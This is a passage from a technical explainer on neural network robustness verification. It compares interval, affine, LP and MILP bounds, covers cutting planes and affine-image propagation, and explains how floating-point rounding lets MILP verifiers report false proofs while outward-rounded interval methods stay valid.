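| Affine arithmetic | [-1, 3] | [-0.5, 2.5] |
| LP relaxation | [0, 3] | [0, 2.5] |
| MILP, solved exactly | [0, 2] | [0, 1.5] |

For y, intersecting the interval and affine ranges gives [0, 3], which happens to match the LP relaxation. For y - 0.5·x1, the intersection is [-0.5, 2.5], which is looser than the LP relaxation's [0, 2.5].

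The difference arises because the LP relaxation applies both bounds together at every input, while the intersection minimizes with each bound separately and then combines the results. Interval arithmetic shows that y ≥ 0, and affine arithmetic shows that y ≥ x1. Subtracting 0.5·x1 from the first bound gives a minimum of -0.5 at x1 = 1, and subtracting it from the second gives -0.5 at x1 = -1, but no input gives -0.5 for both.

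### Which method is always tighter?

In exact arithmetic, the MILP range lies within the LP range, because dropping the integer restrictions can only add solutions. The LP range lies within the ranges from interval arithmetic, DeepZ and DeepPoly if all four use the same l and u for every neuron. This is because the triangle at each neuron fits inside the regions these methods allow, and the linear program also keeps every linear relation between the layers.

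The linear program's bound depends on l and u. With l = -100 and u = 100, it bounds y by 101, whereas affine arithmetic with the correct values gives 3. A verifier that computes its hidden-layer bounds with little computation and solves a linear program only for the output therefore won't necessarily get a tighter output bound than one that computes the hidden-layer bounds more carefully.

Neither interval nor affine arithmetic always gives tighter bounds, because intervals keep a ReLU's output nonnegative while affine forms keep track of the dependence between neurons. The same is true of DeepZ and DeepPoly, since DeepZ's parallel bounding lines are tighter for some networks and DeepPoly's separate slopes are tighter for others.

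Rounding errors can break all of these orderings, because a floating-point solver may wrongly return a range narrower than the true one.

### The limit of treating neurons separately

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) examines how much a verifier can gain by improving its linear bounds while still relaxing each ReLU separately over its own interval. The paper's framework includes DeepZ, Neurify, CROWN and DeepPoly. For ReLU networks, the best method in this framework is the linear program with triangles, provided that the bounds l and u for all hidden neurons are also computed by linear programs.

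Several verifiers approach the problem through its dual, a second optimisation problem whose solutions bound the first. Salman and colleagues proved that the best dual bound equals the best bound from the linear program, even when the dual is derived from the original network instead of the relaxation. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

To find out whether the barrier matters in practice, they solved a linear program for every bound. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time. The next table shows some results for handwritten digits, on networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last three columns give the share of test images that each method failed to prove robust. The "Violated" column gives the share for which a MILP solver found a counterexample, so the true error lies between this figure and the MILP figure.

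| Training | Radius | Violated | MILP | Linear programs | Greedy linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.18% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With linear bounds | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| With linear bounds | 0.3 | 59.85% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

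Wong and Kolter's greedy method, published in 2018, bounds each ReLU with one lower and one upper line and substitutes backwards, without a solver. When the two lines are parallel, it is the same as Fast-Lin, which was as precise as the zonotope-based DeepZ in Singh and colleagues' tests. The last column is therefore the closest to a zonotope result in this comparison.

On the normally and adversarially trained networks, the linear programs closed only 26% to 44% of the gap between the greedy bounds and the MILP solver. The solver left some images undecided after an hour each, so the gap between the greedy bounds and the exact answer is at least as large. On the networks trained with linear bounds, the solver finished every image, and at a radius of 0.3 the linear programs came within 0.32 percentage points of its result.

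Interval bounds follow a similar pattern. They came close to a MILP solver's results on Gowal and colleagues' specially trained networks but were extremely loose on Szász and Bánhelyi's. A figure for a method's looseness is therefore of little use unless we also know how the networks were trained.

None of the LP and MILP figures above are rigorous, because they come from ordinary floating-point solvers. The greedy bounds also lack outward rounding. The resulting numerical errors are unlikely to change the percentages much, but an individual image counted as proved has no rigorous guarantee.

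Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest radius that each method could verify, using ten images per dataset. For normally and adversarially trained digit classifiers, an attack found counterexamples at radii 1.5 to 5 times as large as the verified radius. This gap could partly reflect a weak attack rather than loose bounds. Tjeng and colleagues avoided that ambiguity by computing the exact radius for two small classifiers with 40 and 60 hidden neurons. The best bound from the incomplete methods they tested was less than half the true radius.

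Each unstable neuron adds some error to the bounds, and loose bounds in early layers loosen those in later ones. The triangle also allows z to take any value in [l, u] regardless of the other neurons in its layer. In the running example, the relaxation allows x3 and x4 to reach 1.5 at the same time because it doesn't use the relation between z1 and z2 when it encloses the ReLUs.

### Using a neuron's inputs

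The triangle is the best relaxation for a neuron if the verifier knows only the range of z. But z is a weighted sum, and Tjeng and colleagues note that the ranges of its inputs allow additional valid constraints.

In the running example, x3 = ReLU(x1 + x2) must satisfy

x3 ≤ 1 + x2

because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative. Similarly, x4 = ReLU(x1 - x2) satisfies x4 ≤ 1 - x2. Adding the two constraints gives y ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum. Neither constraint involves both neurons, so the missing information was available for each neuron separately.

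*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops this idea into a general relaxation. A neuron with many inputs has too many of these constraints to list, so the verifier adds only those that would tighten the current solution. The paper reports that a fast method based on these constraints outperformed the strongest possible method limited to triangles. The relaxation still treats a neuron's inputs as independent, which is true of the pixels in an image region but usually not of the neurons in a hidden layer.

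### Constraints on several neurons

A multi-neuron constraint jointly limits the outputs of several ReLUs. In the running example, the pair (z1, z2) lies in the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, so x3 + x4 ≤ 2. Adding this constraint to the linear program makes its upper bound exact.

A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 4,950 pairs and far more groups of three or more, so a verifier has to select a few. Several verifiers use such constraints. According to *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), methods based on linear programming, including those with branch and bound or cutting planes, typically lose effectiveness as the input region grows. A larger region makes more neurons unstable and enlarges each triangle.

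### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that removes solutions of the LP relaxation but no valid solution of the MILP. MILP solvers generate cuts automatically. An earlier verifier, GCP-CROWN, used cuts from a MILP solver in its own fast bound calculations, but on large networks the solver may not produce any before time runs out.

Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, derive cuts from the verifier's own search instead. Their method is called BICCOS. Suppose branch and bound has proved the property for the case where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, meaning that a1 = a3 = 0. Any remaining counterexample must have at least one of them active, so it satisfies

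a1 + a3 ≥ 1

Ordinary branch and bound uses the result only in its own branch. The cut applies everywhere, including branches that have not yet split on either neuron. In general, if the proved case has p neurons fixed as active and others fixed as inactive, the cut is

(sum of a over the active ones) - (sum of a over the inactive ones) ≤ p - 1

Such a cut may exclude inputs the network can receive, but only those for which the property is already proved. It therefore helps decide the property, although the resulting bound may no longer hold for the whole region.

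The running example shows the benefit when proving that y stays below 2.75. With a1 = 0, the linear program gives an upper bound of 2, which proves this case and yields the cut a1 ≥ 1. By symmetry, the case a2 = 0 yields a2 ≥ 1. With both cuts, the bound for the rest of the square falls from 3 to 2, which completes the proof.

A cut that mentions fewer neurons excludes more cases. BICCOS therefore tries to remove neurons from a cut and keeps the shorter version if the remaining restrictions are enough to prove the case. Before the main search, it also explores many shallow search trees to collect cuts, much as the example above splits on one neuron and then separately on the other.

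Zhou and colleagues report that BICCOS can find hundreds of useful cuts and consistently verifies more problems than other leading verifiers on a wide range of benchmarks, including large image classifiers for which cuts from MILP solvers were unavailable. BICCOS is now part of α,β-CROWN.

### Affine-image propagation

Chiu and colleagues divide the looseness of a bound into two parts. Geometric loss comes from replacing the set of possible z values with a larger, simpler set, such as a box. Functional loss comes from using poor linear bounds on the ReLUs over that set. They show that α-CROWN, which optimises the slopes of its lower linear bounds, has no functional loss on a box, so its remaining error at each layer comes from the box.

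Their method keeps a tighter set than the box. If a layer's inputs lie in a known set, the possible values of z are the image of that set under the layer's weights and biases, which they call an affine image. In the running example, the affine image of the square is the diamond, while the box around the diamond also contains the impossible pair (2, 2). Over the diamond, the best linear upper bound on x3 + x4 is 2.

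The published results use a different kind of input region. So far, each pixel could change independently by up to a fixed amount, which makes the region a box. Chiu and colleagues instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole change, which makes the region a ball. A box fits a ball poorly because, in n dimensions, the corners of the surrounding box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for an image with 784 pixels.

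An earlier version of the method enclosed the z values in an ellipsoid whose axes had to be parallel to the coordinate axes. Multiplying by a weight matrix usually tilts an ellipsoid, so this enclosure could be far too wide in some directions. The affine image keeps the tilt and is exact at the first layer for these input regions. In later layers, it carries over the errors in the previous layer's set.

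Finding the best linear bound over such a set normally requires semidefinite programming, which is more general than linear programming but much slower. Chiu and colleagues replace its most computationally demanding constraint with a stricter condition that a graphics processor can check quickly, which keeps the bounds valid but may make them looser. On five networks for digits and small colour photographs, the method improved verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods, and by 27% to 63.5% when combined with branch and bound. The method also extends to boxes, but these figures don't measure the improvement there.

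### One tight bound or many loose ones

A verifier can spend its time on a few tight bounds or on many loose ones. To prove that y stays below 2.75, a MILP solver without cuts needs five linear programs, one for the whole square and four after splitting on the two neurons. The branch-and-bound program from the previous section needs three affine bounds, or seven interval bounds if it splits only x2. The interval and affine methods take much less computation here, because an interval bound takes about as much work as running the network twice.

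When the threshold is 2.001, the MILP solver still needs only five linear programs, while the affine program needs 77 bounds and the interval program 4,095. The solver's advantage grows as the margin shrinks, because it splits on neurons and reaches the exact maximum after finitely many steps.

Each further round of splitting can double the number of boxes. A bound that takes 1,000 times as long to compute therefore makes up for the extra time if it saves about ten rounds in every branch, since 2^10 is 1,024. Such a saving is plausible for an image classifier, where splitting one pixel's range barely changes the bound. It is less likely for a network with five inputs, where a few splits make many neurons stable.

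The comparison also depends on hardware. Graphics processors can bound many boxes at once with interval or affine arithmetic, but linear programming solvers benefit much less from them. Zhou and colleagues consider solving a linear program for every neuron too slow for large networks. Most current verifiers use bounds that are faster to compute, and they split more often.

Many verifiers use both kinds of bound on the same problem. In MIPVerify, starting with intervals cut the average time from 7.77 to 3.52 seconds without weakening the final encoding, because the program called the solver only for neurons whose sign the intervals had not determined. Almost all of the 3.52 seconds went into finding the bounds l and u, and solving the MILP took 0.08 seconds.

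## How do rounding errors make a MILP verifier wrong?

Floating-point MILP solvers are usually accurate, but their results are not guaranteed to be correct. MIPVerify uses Gurobi's solver by default, and Gurobi acknowledges in the solver's manual that it cannot prove mathematically that the solution returned for a MILP is optimal.

### False alarms and false proofs

To check a property, a verifier can use the solver to search for a point that satisfies the network's constraints and violates the property. If the solver finds one, the verifier reports a counterexample. If the solver returns "infeasible", meaning no such point exists, the verifier reports that the property holds.

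Some rounding errors enlarge the feasible set (the points that satisfy the constraints). The solver may then return a point that the network cannot produce. Running the network on the reported input exposes this false alarm.

Other rounding errors shrink the feasible set or make the solver discard a search branch that contains a solution. The solver can then miss a real counterexample, and the verifier reports a false proof, with no input that could be run through the network to check the result.

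Neuron bounds l and u that are too wide only slow the solver down, but bounds that are too narrow can exclude valid inputs.

### Tolerances

For an unstable neuron with output x, the encoding includes the constraints x ≥ z and x ≤ z - l·(1 - a). When a = 1, they force x = z. Suppose that z = 0.1 and l = -10^6, and that the computer evaluates the right-hand side of the second constraint as (z - l) + l·a. The exact value of z - l is 1,000,000.1, but the nearest 64-bit floating-point number is slightly smaller, so the final result is 0.09999999998. The constraints now require x to be at least 0.1 and at most 0.09999999998, which is impossible. A solver that applied them literally would reject a calculation that the network performs.

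Solvers therefore accept small violations. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives default tolerances of 10^-6 for constraints and 10^-5 for integrality. According to an earlier version of the page, *Tolerances and user-scaling*, a constraint counts as satisfied if its violation is no larger than the tolerance. A variable counts as an integer if it is within the tolerance of a whole number.

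The integer tolerance can cause large errors when u is large. The encoding also requires x ≤ u·a, so that a neuron with a = 0 outputs 0. If u = 10^6, the solver may set a = 10^-5 and still treat it as 0. The constraint is then x ≤ 10, so a neuron that is supposedly off may output 10. In the running example, where u = 2, the same tolerance allows an output of only 0.00002.

A Gurobi user ran into this problem in an unrelated model. In the forum thread *Unexpected rouding errors* (2015), Renan Garcia explained that a variable that should have been zero could reach 0.045 because the solver treated 10^-5 as zero. The user had found that multiplying both sides of the constraint by 100 gave correct results, although the two versions are algebraically equivalent.

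The tolerances let the solver accept points that slightly violate a constraint. This enlarges the feasible set, so this kind of error tends to cause false alarms. But the tolerances are not a safety margin against false proofs, because they don't make the solver search for all such points.

The tolerances can also be too small. Zombori points out that Gurobi's tolerances are absolute, so they don't grow with the numbers in the model. With l = -10^12 in the calculation above, the right-hand side comes out 0.000024 too low, which is 24 times the tolerance for constraints. A solver that evaluated the constraint in this order would therefore reject the network's real output. If that output belonged to the only counterexample, the verifier would wrongly report that the property had been proved.

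Gurobi's *Solver Parameters to Manage Numerical Issues* says that adjusting tolerances generally doesn't help with numerical trouble. It also warns that cuts can contribute to it in some models. A cut with a slightly wrong coefficient might remove a valid solution. A model can also be so close to the boundary of infeasibility that the verdict depends on the tolerance. Gurobi suggests tightening the constraint tolerance to 10^-9 to check for this, which could change a verifier's answer from "violated" to "holds".

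### From a wrong bound to a missing neuron

Errors can enter before the solver starts its final search. Gurobi's *Guidelines for Numerical Issues* lists rounding coefficients during model building as one of four main causes of unreliable results. The weights often cause no rounding error, because a 32-bit weight fits exactly into a 64-bit coefficient. But the verifier also computes some coefficients, including l and u, and these contain rounding errors.

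MIPVerify finds l and u layer by layer, so the result of one optimisation becomes a constant in the next. Suppose the running example had another neuron after y, with input

z3 = y - 1.9999999

Since y reaches 2, the true upper bound on z3 is 10^-7. If the solver returned 1.9999998 as the maximum of y, the verifier would compute an upper bound of -10^-7 on z3, treat the neuron as always off, and replace its output with the constant 0.

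A more careful solver in the last step could not undo this decision, because the neuron no longer appears in the model. Here, removing the neuron discards an output of at most 10^-7, which a later weight of 10 would turn into an error of at most 10^-6. A wrong stability decision therefore has a large effect only if the bound was far off or later weights are very large.

If l is too high, the verifier may wrongly treat a neuron as always on and replace its output with z. The MILP model then gives the neuron a small negative output where the network outputs 0.

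In Zombori's experiments with MILP verification, the solver often declared models infeasible when he had inputs that proved they were feasible. He attributes this to numerical instability. Constraints that are only slightly too strict can cause this, since later optimisations reuse them and may amplify the error.

MIPVerify can also miss real counterexamples without any rounding error. According to Zombori, it counts an input as a counterexample only if a wrong label outscores the right one by at least a small positive constant, which excludes counterexamples with a smaller lead.

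### A sum that cancels

A group at the University of Szeged showed that the error can be as large as the output itself. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network of six neurons around the sum

ω - ω + 1

where ω is at least 2^54. The exact result is 1, but as in the earlier example with 2^54, 64-bit arithmetic gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 before it subtracts ω.

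The network adds the 1 last, so it computes the sum correctly. A MILP solver may reorder its calculations, and the verifier has little control over this. MIPVerify's answer was therefore wrong both for the network in exact arithmetic and for the network as the group ran it.

The network's input is a single number between 0 and 1, and its label changes at 0.5. The group used MIPVerify to check whether any input in this range gets a different label from 0.75. The correct answer is always yes, because 0 does. They tested 8,500 networks, combining each of 17 values of ω, from 2^54 to 2^70, with 500 random values of another weight. With each of three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK, MIPVerify wrongly reported that none of the networks had a counterexample.

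Zombori traced the failure to both the bound computation and the solver. In many cases, MIPVerify had already fixed the output at zero for the neuron with the cancelling sum while computing bounds, so the solver could not find the right answer. In later experiments, the neuron sometimes remained in the model, but the solver still found no solution.

The group then altered a digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues had verified. Every test image now had a counterexample within a radius of 0.05. The correct adversarial error (the share of test images that are not robust) at a radius of 0.1 was therefore 100%, but MIPVerify with Gurobi reported 4.38%, the same as for the original classifier. It flagged 438 of the 10,000 test images and wrongly passed the other 9,562.

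Ordinary testing did better on this network. Zombori and colleagues ran two standard attacks, one of which succeeded on more than 30% of the images and the other on more than 90%. However, they could also build a version on which both attacks did no better than on the original classifier.

They also tried four other verifiers, with minimal changes to the programs and no tuning. They describe these results as preliminary.

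| Verifier | Small network | Altered digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | Correct | Not tested |
| Neurify | Wrong for radii above about 0.85 | Wrongly reported all 1,000 tested images as safe |
| nnenum | Correct, but wrong on a slightly modified version | 180 of 980 wrongly reported as safe, the rest undecided |
| RefinePoly | Not tested | 33 of 980 wrongly reported as safe, the rest undecided |

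RefinePoly combines DeepPoly with a MILP solver, and nnenum uses linear programs to track exact sets of reachable values. A programming error may partly explain Neurify's result, since its bounds included infinite and undefined values. ReluVal, the only one of the four that works purely with symbolic intervals, found the counterexample in every test. It was tested only on the small network, because its program could not process the digit classifier's convolutional layers.

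### Perturbing the weights

The false proofs depend on two large numbers cancelling exactly. Zombori and colleagues therefore suggest changing every weight and bias by a tiny random amount before verification. With relative noise of up to 10^-9, a weight of 2^54 changes by up to about 18 million. The difference between the two large terms is then almost always far larger than the 1 that rounding erased.

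If this difference is negative, the neuron always outputs 0. The network then no longer has the behaviour that the verifier missed, so a proof that it is safe can be correct. If the difference is positive, the behaviour remains, but it no longer depends on whether rounding removes the 1, so the solver is much more likely to find it. Each outcome has a probability of about one half.

The group measured detection only on perturbed networks that had kept the behaviour. MIPVerify with Gurobi then gave the right answer for all the small networks. For the digit classifier, the group chose one such perturbation at each noise level. The table compares the adversarial error that MIPVerify reported for the original and altered classifiers. The correct figure for the altered classifier is 100% in every row.

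| Relative noise | Original classifier | Altered classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.38% | 4.38% |
| 10^-3 | 4.37% | 75.85% |
| 10^-6 | 4.38% | 91.03% |
| 10^-9 | 4.38% | 98.3% |

The remedy has almost no effect on the original classifier, whose accuracy on the test images stayed at 98.11% for noise of 10^-4 or less. But false proofs remain for the altered classifier, on 1.7% of the images in the best result and about 24% in the worst.

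Zombori has no firm explanation for why smaller noise worked better. He suspects that larger noise leaves a larger difference between the two terms, in the range of 10^8 to 10^14, and that numbers of this size cause other problems for the solver.

A proof for a network with perturbed weights is not guaranteed to hold for the original network, which may still have the behaviour that the noise removed. The group proposes either approving the perturbed network instead of the original or repeating the verification with new random noise until the chance of missing the behaviour is acceptably small.

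Their remedy targets exact cancellation and does not make the solver's other calculations reliable. The group expects that other numerical attacks are possible.

### Networks that nobody had tampered with

A MILP verifier can produce false proofs even for ordinary networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard trained two image classifiers to be robust, one for handwritten digits and one for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Without altering the weights, they looked for versions of test images that MIPVerify only just judged robust, then searched the surrounding region for an image that the network mislabelled.

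They tested 32 images from each dataset with five PyTorch algorithms for computing the convolutional layers. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a counterexample in a region that MIPVerify had declared free of them. Of these cases, 16 involved digits and 66 involved photographs. The fastest algorithm, which also had the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Rounding makes a network's computed output fluctuate slightly even where the exact function is smooth. Jia and Rinard changed one pixel by at most 10^-6 and found that the outputs moved by up to about 2 × 10^-6 with four of the five algorithms and 4 × 10^-4 with the fifth. If the verifier's margin is smaller than these fluctuations, rounding in the network can change the label.

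In some of the 82 cases, MIPVerify's answer may have been correct for the network in exact arithmetic and wrong only for the network as PyTorch ran it, so these results don't show that Gurobi solved its problem incorrectly every time. The practical consequence is the same, because the network as run gave a label that MIPVerify had ruled out.

### How likely are such errors without an adversary?

Jia and Rinard deliberately searched for images with almost no margin, so 82 in 320 is not an error rate for normal use. For most images, an error of 10^-6 would not change the answer. The property y < 2.75 in the running example has a margin of 0.75, so only an error several hundred thousand times larger could produce a false proof or a false alarm.

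The perturbation experiment is also somewhat reassuring. With noise of 10^-6 and 10^-9, Zombori and colleagues got the same verdict on the original classifier for every test image. If many verdicts had depended on rounding errors, some would probably have changed. But this was a single classifier, trained in a way that makes verification easy, and the test could not detect an error that occurs both with and without the noise.

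Other networks may be less favourable. Gurobi recommends avoiding large constants like u in the constraint x ≤ u·a and keeping a model's coefficients within six orders of magnitude of each other. It also recommends that the smallest meaningful coefficient be at least ten times the tolerance, so at least 10^-5. A network with hundreds of thousands of weights scattered around zero will probably have some smaller in magnitude than this, although such small weights rarely matter much.

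Loose bounds are a more serious concern. Interval bounds can be very wide, as they were for Szász and Bánhelyi's largest network. If a neuron had u = 500, the integer tolerance would let it output 0.005 when it should output 0. MIPVerify's linear programs usually tighten such bounds, which makes the model more reliable and faster to solve.

Some common tasks involve margins close to zero, where rounding errors can change the verifier's answer. A search for the largest radius at which a network is robust must test radii where the margin is almost zero. Rounding errors can decide the last few of these tests, so the reported radius may be slightly too large. The same errors can decide the result when a designer keeps adjusting a network until it just passes verification.

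Jia and Rinard mention earlier reports that Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally gave incorrect results on large benchmarks. A false proof usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample, so there are probably more false proofs than the known cases.

Without an adversary, large errors are probably rare in networks with moderate weights and clear margins. This estimate doesn't apply if the network's supplier benefits from a false proof, for example when a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an outside network.

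Zombori considers MILP results reliable enough in average cases but not as proofs. When a MILP solver reports that no counterexample exists, his verification software returns "possibly safe" rather than "proven safe".

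## Why do interval and affine bounds survive rounding error?

Interval and affine programs use the same floating-point numbers as MILP solvers, so their calculations contain rounding errors too. But for each operation, the program can control the direction of the error or bound its size, so that rounding makes the bounds looser but never invalid.

### Outward rounding

IEEE 754, the floating-point standard that most processors follow, offers several rounding modes. The usual mode picks the nearest representable number. Rounding down gives the largest representable number not above the exact result, and rounding up gives the smallest one not below it. Outward rounding means rounding the lower end of an interval down and the upper end up. IEEE 1788, a standard for interval arithmetic, builds its operations on those of IEEE 754, and Zombori points out that its guarantees therefore apply on most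 CPUs.

In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (2^54 + 1) - 2^54 gives 0. The exact value of 2^54 + 1 lies between the representable neighbours 2^54 and 2^54 + 4, so an interval program calculates

2^54 + 1 → [2^54, 2^54 + 4]

[2^54, 2^54 + 4] - 2^54 → [0, 4]

The second step needs no rounding. The resulting interval is wide, but it contains the true value, 1. A verifier using this interval could not conclude that a neuron with such a sum as its input is always off. MIPVerify often reached that wrong conclusion on the network built to make it fail.

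Outward rounding widens intervals very little when the numbers are of ordinary size. For 0.1 + 0.2, the two ends are about 5.6 × 10^-17 apart. Errors can still grow from layer to layer. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* gives an example in which a neuron's output lies between 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-8, but the computer keeps only seven decimal places. Rounding to nearest turns the interval into [0, 0], and multiplying by a weight of 1,000 leaves it at [0, 0], when the correct result is [10^-5, 2 × 10^-5]. Outward rounding gives [0, 10^-7] before the multiplication and [0, 10^-4] after it, which contains the correct interval.

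The program also has to round the numbers in the verification problem. The decimal 0.1 has no exact binary representation, so the program must slightly widen a region that extends 0.1 to either side of a pixel's value. It must tighten thresholds instead. The 64-bit number nearest to 2.1 is slightly above 2.1, so to prove y < 2.1, the program should compare its upper bound on y with the next lower 64-bit number.

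### The enclosure theorem

For a single addition, suppose that x1 lies in [l1, u1] and x2 in [l2, u2]. Then x1 + x2 is at least l1 + l2. Rounding l1 + l2 down gives a number L that is no larger, so

L ≤ l1 + l2 ≤ x1 + x2

The same argument with rounding up gives the upper end. For multiplication, the smallest and largest products occur at the ends of the two intervals, so the program calculates the four products of ends and takes the smallest rounded down and the largest rounded up. If one factor is a fixed weight, two products are enough.

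The interval also contains the result a computer gets when it adds x1 and x2 in ordinary arithmetic. Rounding preserves order, so if the lower bound L is representable and the exact sum is at least L, the rounded sum is also at least L in any rounding mode.

Zombori extends this step to longer calculations by induction. For any expression whose brackets fix the order of every operation, such as ((a·b) + (c·d)) + e, he proves that the floating-point result lies in the interval that outward rounding gives for the same expression. At the start, every number lies in its own interval, which may have zero width. The proof takes an operation whose operands are already known and replaces it with a new symbol. By the one-operation step, the symbol's floating-point value lies in the interval computed for that operation. The new expression therefore has one operation fewer, and every number in it still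 lies in its interval. Repeating this until no operations remain proves the theorem.

Zombori's theorem covers addition, multiplication and division, and he writes subtraction as adding -1 times a number. A neural network also needs the ReLU, which is easy to include because its interval rule needs no rounding, since ReLU(z) is either 0 or z.

The same induction, applied to exact values instead of floating-point ones, shows that the interval contains the network's exact output. This holds for any order of additions, because the order doesn't affect an exact sum. The guarantee for floating-point results holds only if the network adds its terms in the same order as the interval program.

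The bounds remain valid after overflow if the program handles undefined results. When a result exceeds the largest representable number, rounding up gives infinity, which is a valid but useless upper bound. Later operations such as infinity minus infinity are undefined, and the program must then treat the box as undecided.

### Why branch and bound keeps the guarantee

Branch and bound discards a box only when its upper bound U is below the threshold T. With outward rounding, U is never below the true maximum on the box, despite rounding errors in computing it. The proof therefore holds as long as the discarded boxes cover the whole input region.

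To cover the region, neighbouring boxes must share their split points. ReluVal cuts an interval [l, u] at the computed midpoint and uses that same number as the upper end of one half and the lower end of the other, so the halves leave no gap even if rounding puts the midpoint slightly off centre. Other ways of cutting can miss part of the region. If a program divides the range [0, 1] of x1 into ten slices by repeatedly adding 0.1 in 64-bit arithmetic, the last slice ends at 0.9999999999999999. The slices then leave out the edge x1 = 1, where the running example reaches its maximum. Setting the last end to 1 directly avoids this.

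Outward rounding also makes decisions about stable neurons safe. In the previous section, a MILP verifier wrongly removed a neuron with input z3 = y - 1.9999999 because the solver's maximum for y was slightly too low. An interval program's upper bound on y is never below 2, so its upper bound on z3 stays positive and the program keeps the neuron.

Most choices in the search need no rounding control. If a rounding error changes the smear values and ReluVal cuts a different input, the proof may take longer, but it remains valid. However, ReluVal also uses its gradient bounds to skip parts of the region. If these bounds show that the output always rises or always falls with an input, ReluVal checks only the two ends of that input's range, where the output is largest and smallest. A rounding error that gave the gradient the wrong sign could make ReluVal skip a counterexample, so the gradient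 bounds need outward rounding too.

Interval arithmetic can also prove that a suspected counterexample is real. The program treats the input as a box of zero width and bounds the output y there. If the lower bound is at least T, the network violates y < T in exact arithmetic.

### Rounding in affine forms

Outward rounding doesn't carry over directly to affine forms, because their coefficients also record how quantities depend on each other. For example, take the forms p = e1/3 and q = e1 on a computer that keeps two decimal places. Rounding the coefficient of p up to 0.34 widens the range of p, which seems safe. But the program would then calculate

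q - 2·p = e1 - 0.68·e1 = 0.32·e1

This gives the range [-0.32, 0.32], which is narrower than the true range [-1/3, 1/3]. Rounding the coefficient down to 0.33 would make the range of p itself too narrow, so neither rounding direction is always safe.

The solution is to round each coefficient to the nearest number, bound the error, and add that bound as the coefficient of a new noise symbol. With two decimal places, rounding to nearest changes a number by at most 0.005, so

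p = 0.33·e1 + 0.005·e2

for some value of e2 between -1 and 1. The difference is now

q - 2·p = 0.34·e1 - 0.01·e2

with the range [-0.35, 0.35], which contains the true one. In 64-bit arithmetic, the error in representing 1/3 is at most 2^-55, or about 2.8 × 10^-17.

An affine form needs only one new symbol to cover the rounding errors in its centre and all its coefficients, however many there are. The program adds up the bounds on these errors, rounding the total up.

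The slope of an unstable ReLU, s = u/(u - l), often has no exact representation either. This is harmless because the program can use the rounded slope, recalculate the gap between the lines for that slope, and round the gap up.

These extra symbols take up memory. An unstable neuron doesn't need one, because the program can add the rounding error to the coefficient of the symbol that the ReLU already introduces. But a neuron that is always on now needs a symbol. The digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons, half of them unstable, had 2,832 noise symbols in exact arithmetic. With rounding errors included, it could have up to 784 + 4·1,024 = 4,880.

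A program can also store each coefficient as an interval. In the example, p = [0.33, 0.34]·e1, so q - 2·p = [0.32, 0.34]·e1, which lies in [-0.34, 0.34]. This bound is slightly tighter than the one with a new symbol, but storing intervals doubles the number of stored coefficients. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) uses interval coefficients in GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors.

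### Bounding the error of a whole sum

Another approach is to calculate in ordinary arithmetic and then widen the result by a bound on the total error. A neuron's weighted sum is a dot product, w1·x1 + ... + wn·xn, and there is a standard bound on the rounding error of a dot product.

The derivation starts from one operation. If no result is too large or too small for the number format, the computed result of an operation equals the exact one times 1 + δ, where the size of δ is at most u. This constant u is the unit roundoff, not to be confused with a neuron's upper bound. It is 2^-53 in 64-bit arithmetic and 2^-24 in 32-bit arithmetic. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, quote a lemma that combines n such factors. Their product is 1 + θ, where the size of θ is at most

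n·u/(1 - n·u)

as long as n·u is below 1. In a dot product, each term wi·xi goes through one multiplication and at most n - 1 additions, so it picks up at most n factors. Adding up the errors of all the terms gives

|computed sum - exact sum| ≤ n·u/(1 - n·u) · (|w1·x1| + ... + |wn·xn|)

The bound holds for any order of additions, because each term goes through at most n - 1 of them. For a neuron with 784 inputs, the first factor is about 8.7 × 10^-14 in 64-bit arithmetic and 4.7 × 10^-5 in 32-bit arithmetic. If the absolute values of the products add up to 100, the error is at most 8.7 × 10^-12 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.0047 in 32-bit arithmetic.

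The error bound is wide when large terms cancel, because the sum of absolute products is then much larger than the sum itself. For (2^54 + 1) - 2^54, treated as three terms with weights of 1 or -1, the absolute values add up to just over 2^55 and the error bound is about 12. The computed result is 0, so the exact value is only known to lie between about -12 and 12, whereas outward rounding gave [0, 4].

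This method lets the program use a fast matrix library without ever changing the rounding mode. The program can also do some of the work before verification starts. If all inputs to a layer lie between -B and B, the sum of absolute products is at most B·(|w1| + ... + |wn|), so the program can add up the absolute weights once for each neuron. It must round up here too, or add a small allowance for rounding errors.

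The formula needs a correction for very small numbers, whose rounding errors are not proportional to their size. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) adds a fixed allowance of half the smallest positive number in the format for each multiplication. Some systems replace these tiny results with zero, which requires a larger allowance. The program must also rule out overflow, where a result exceeds the largest representable number.

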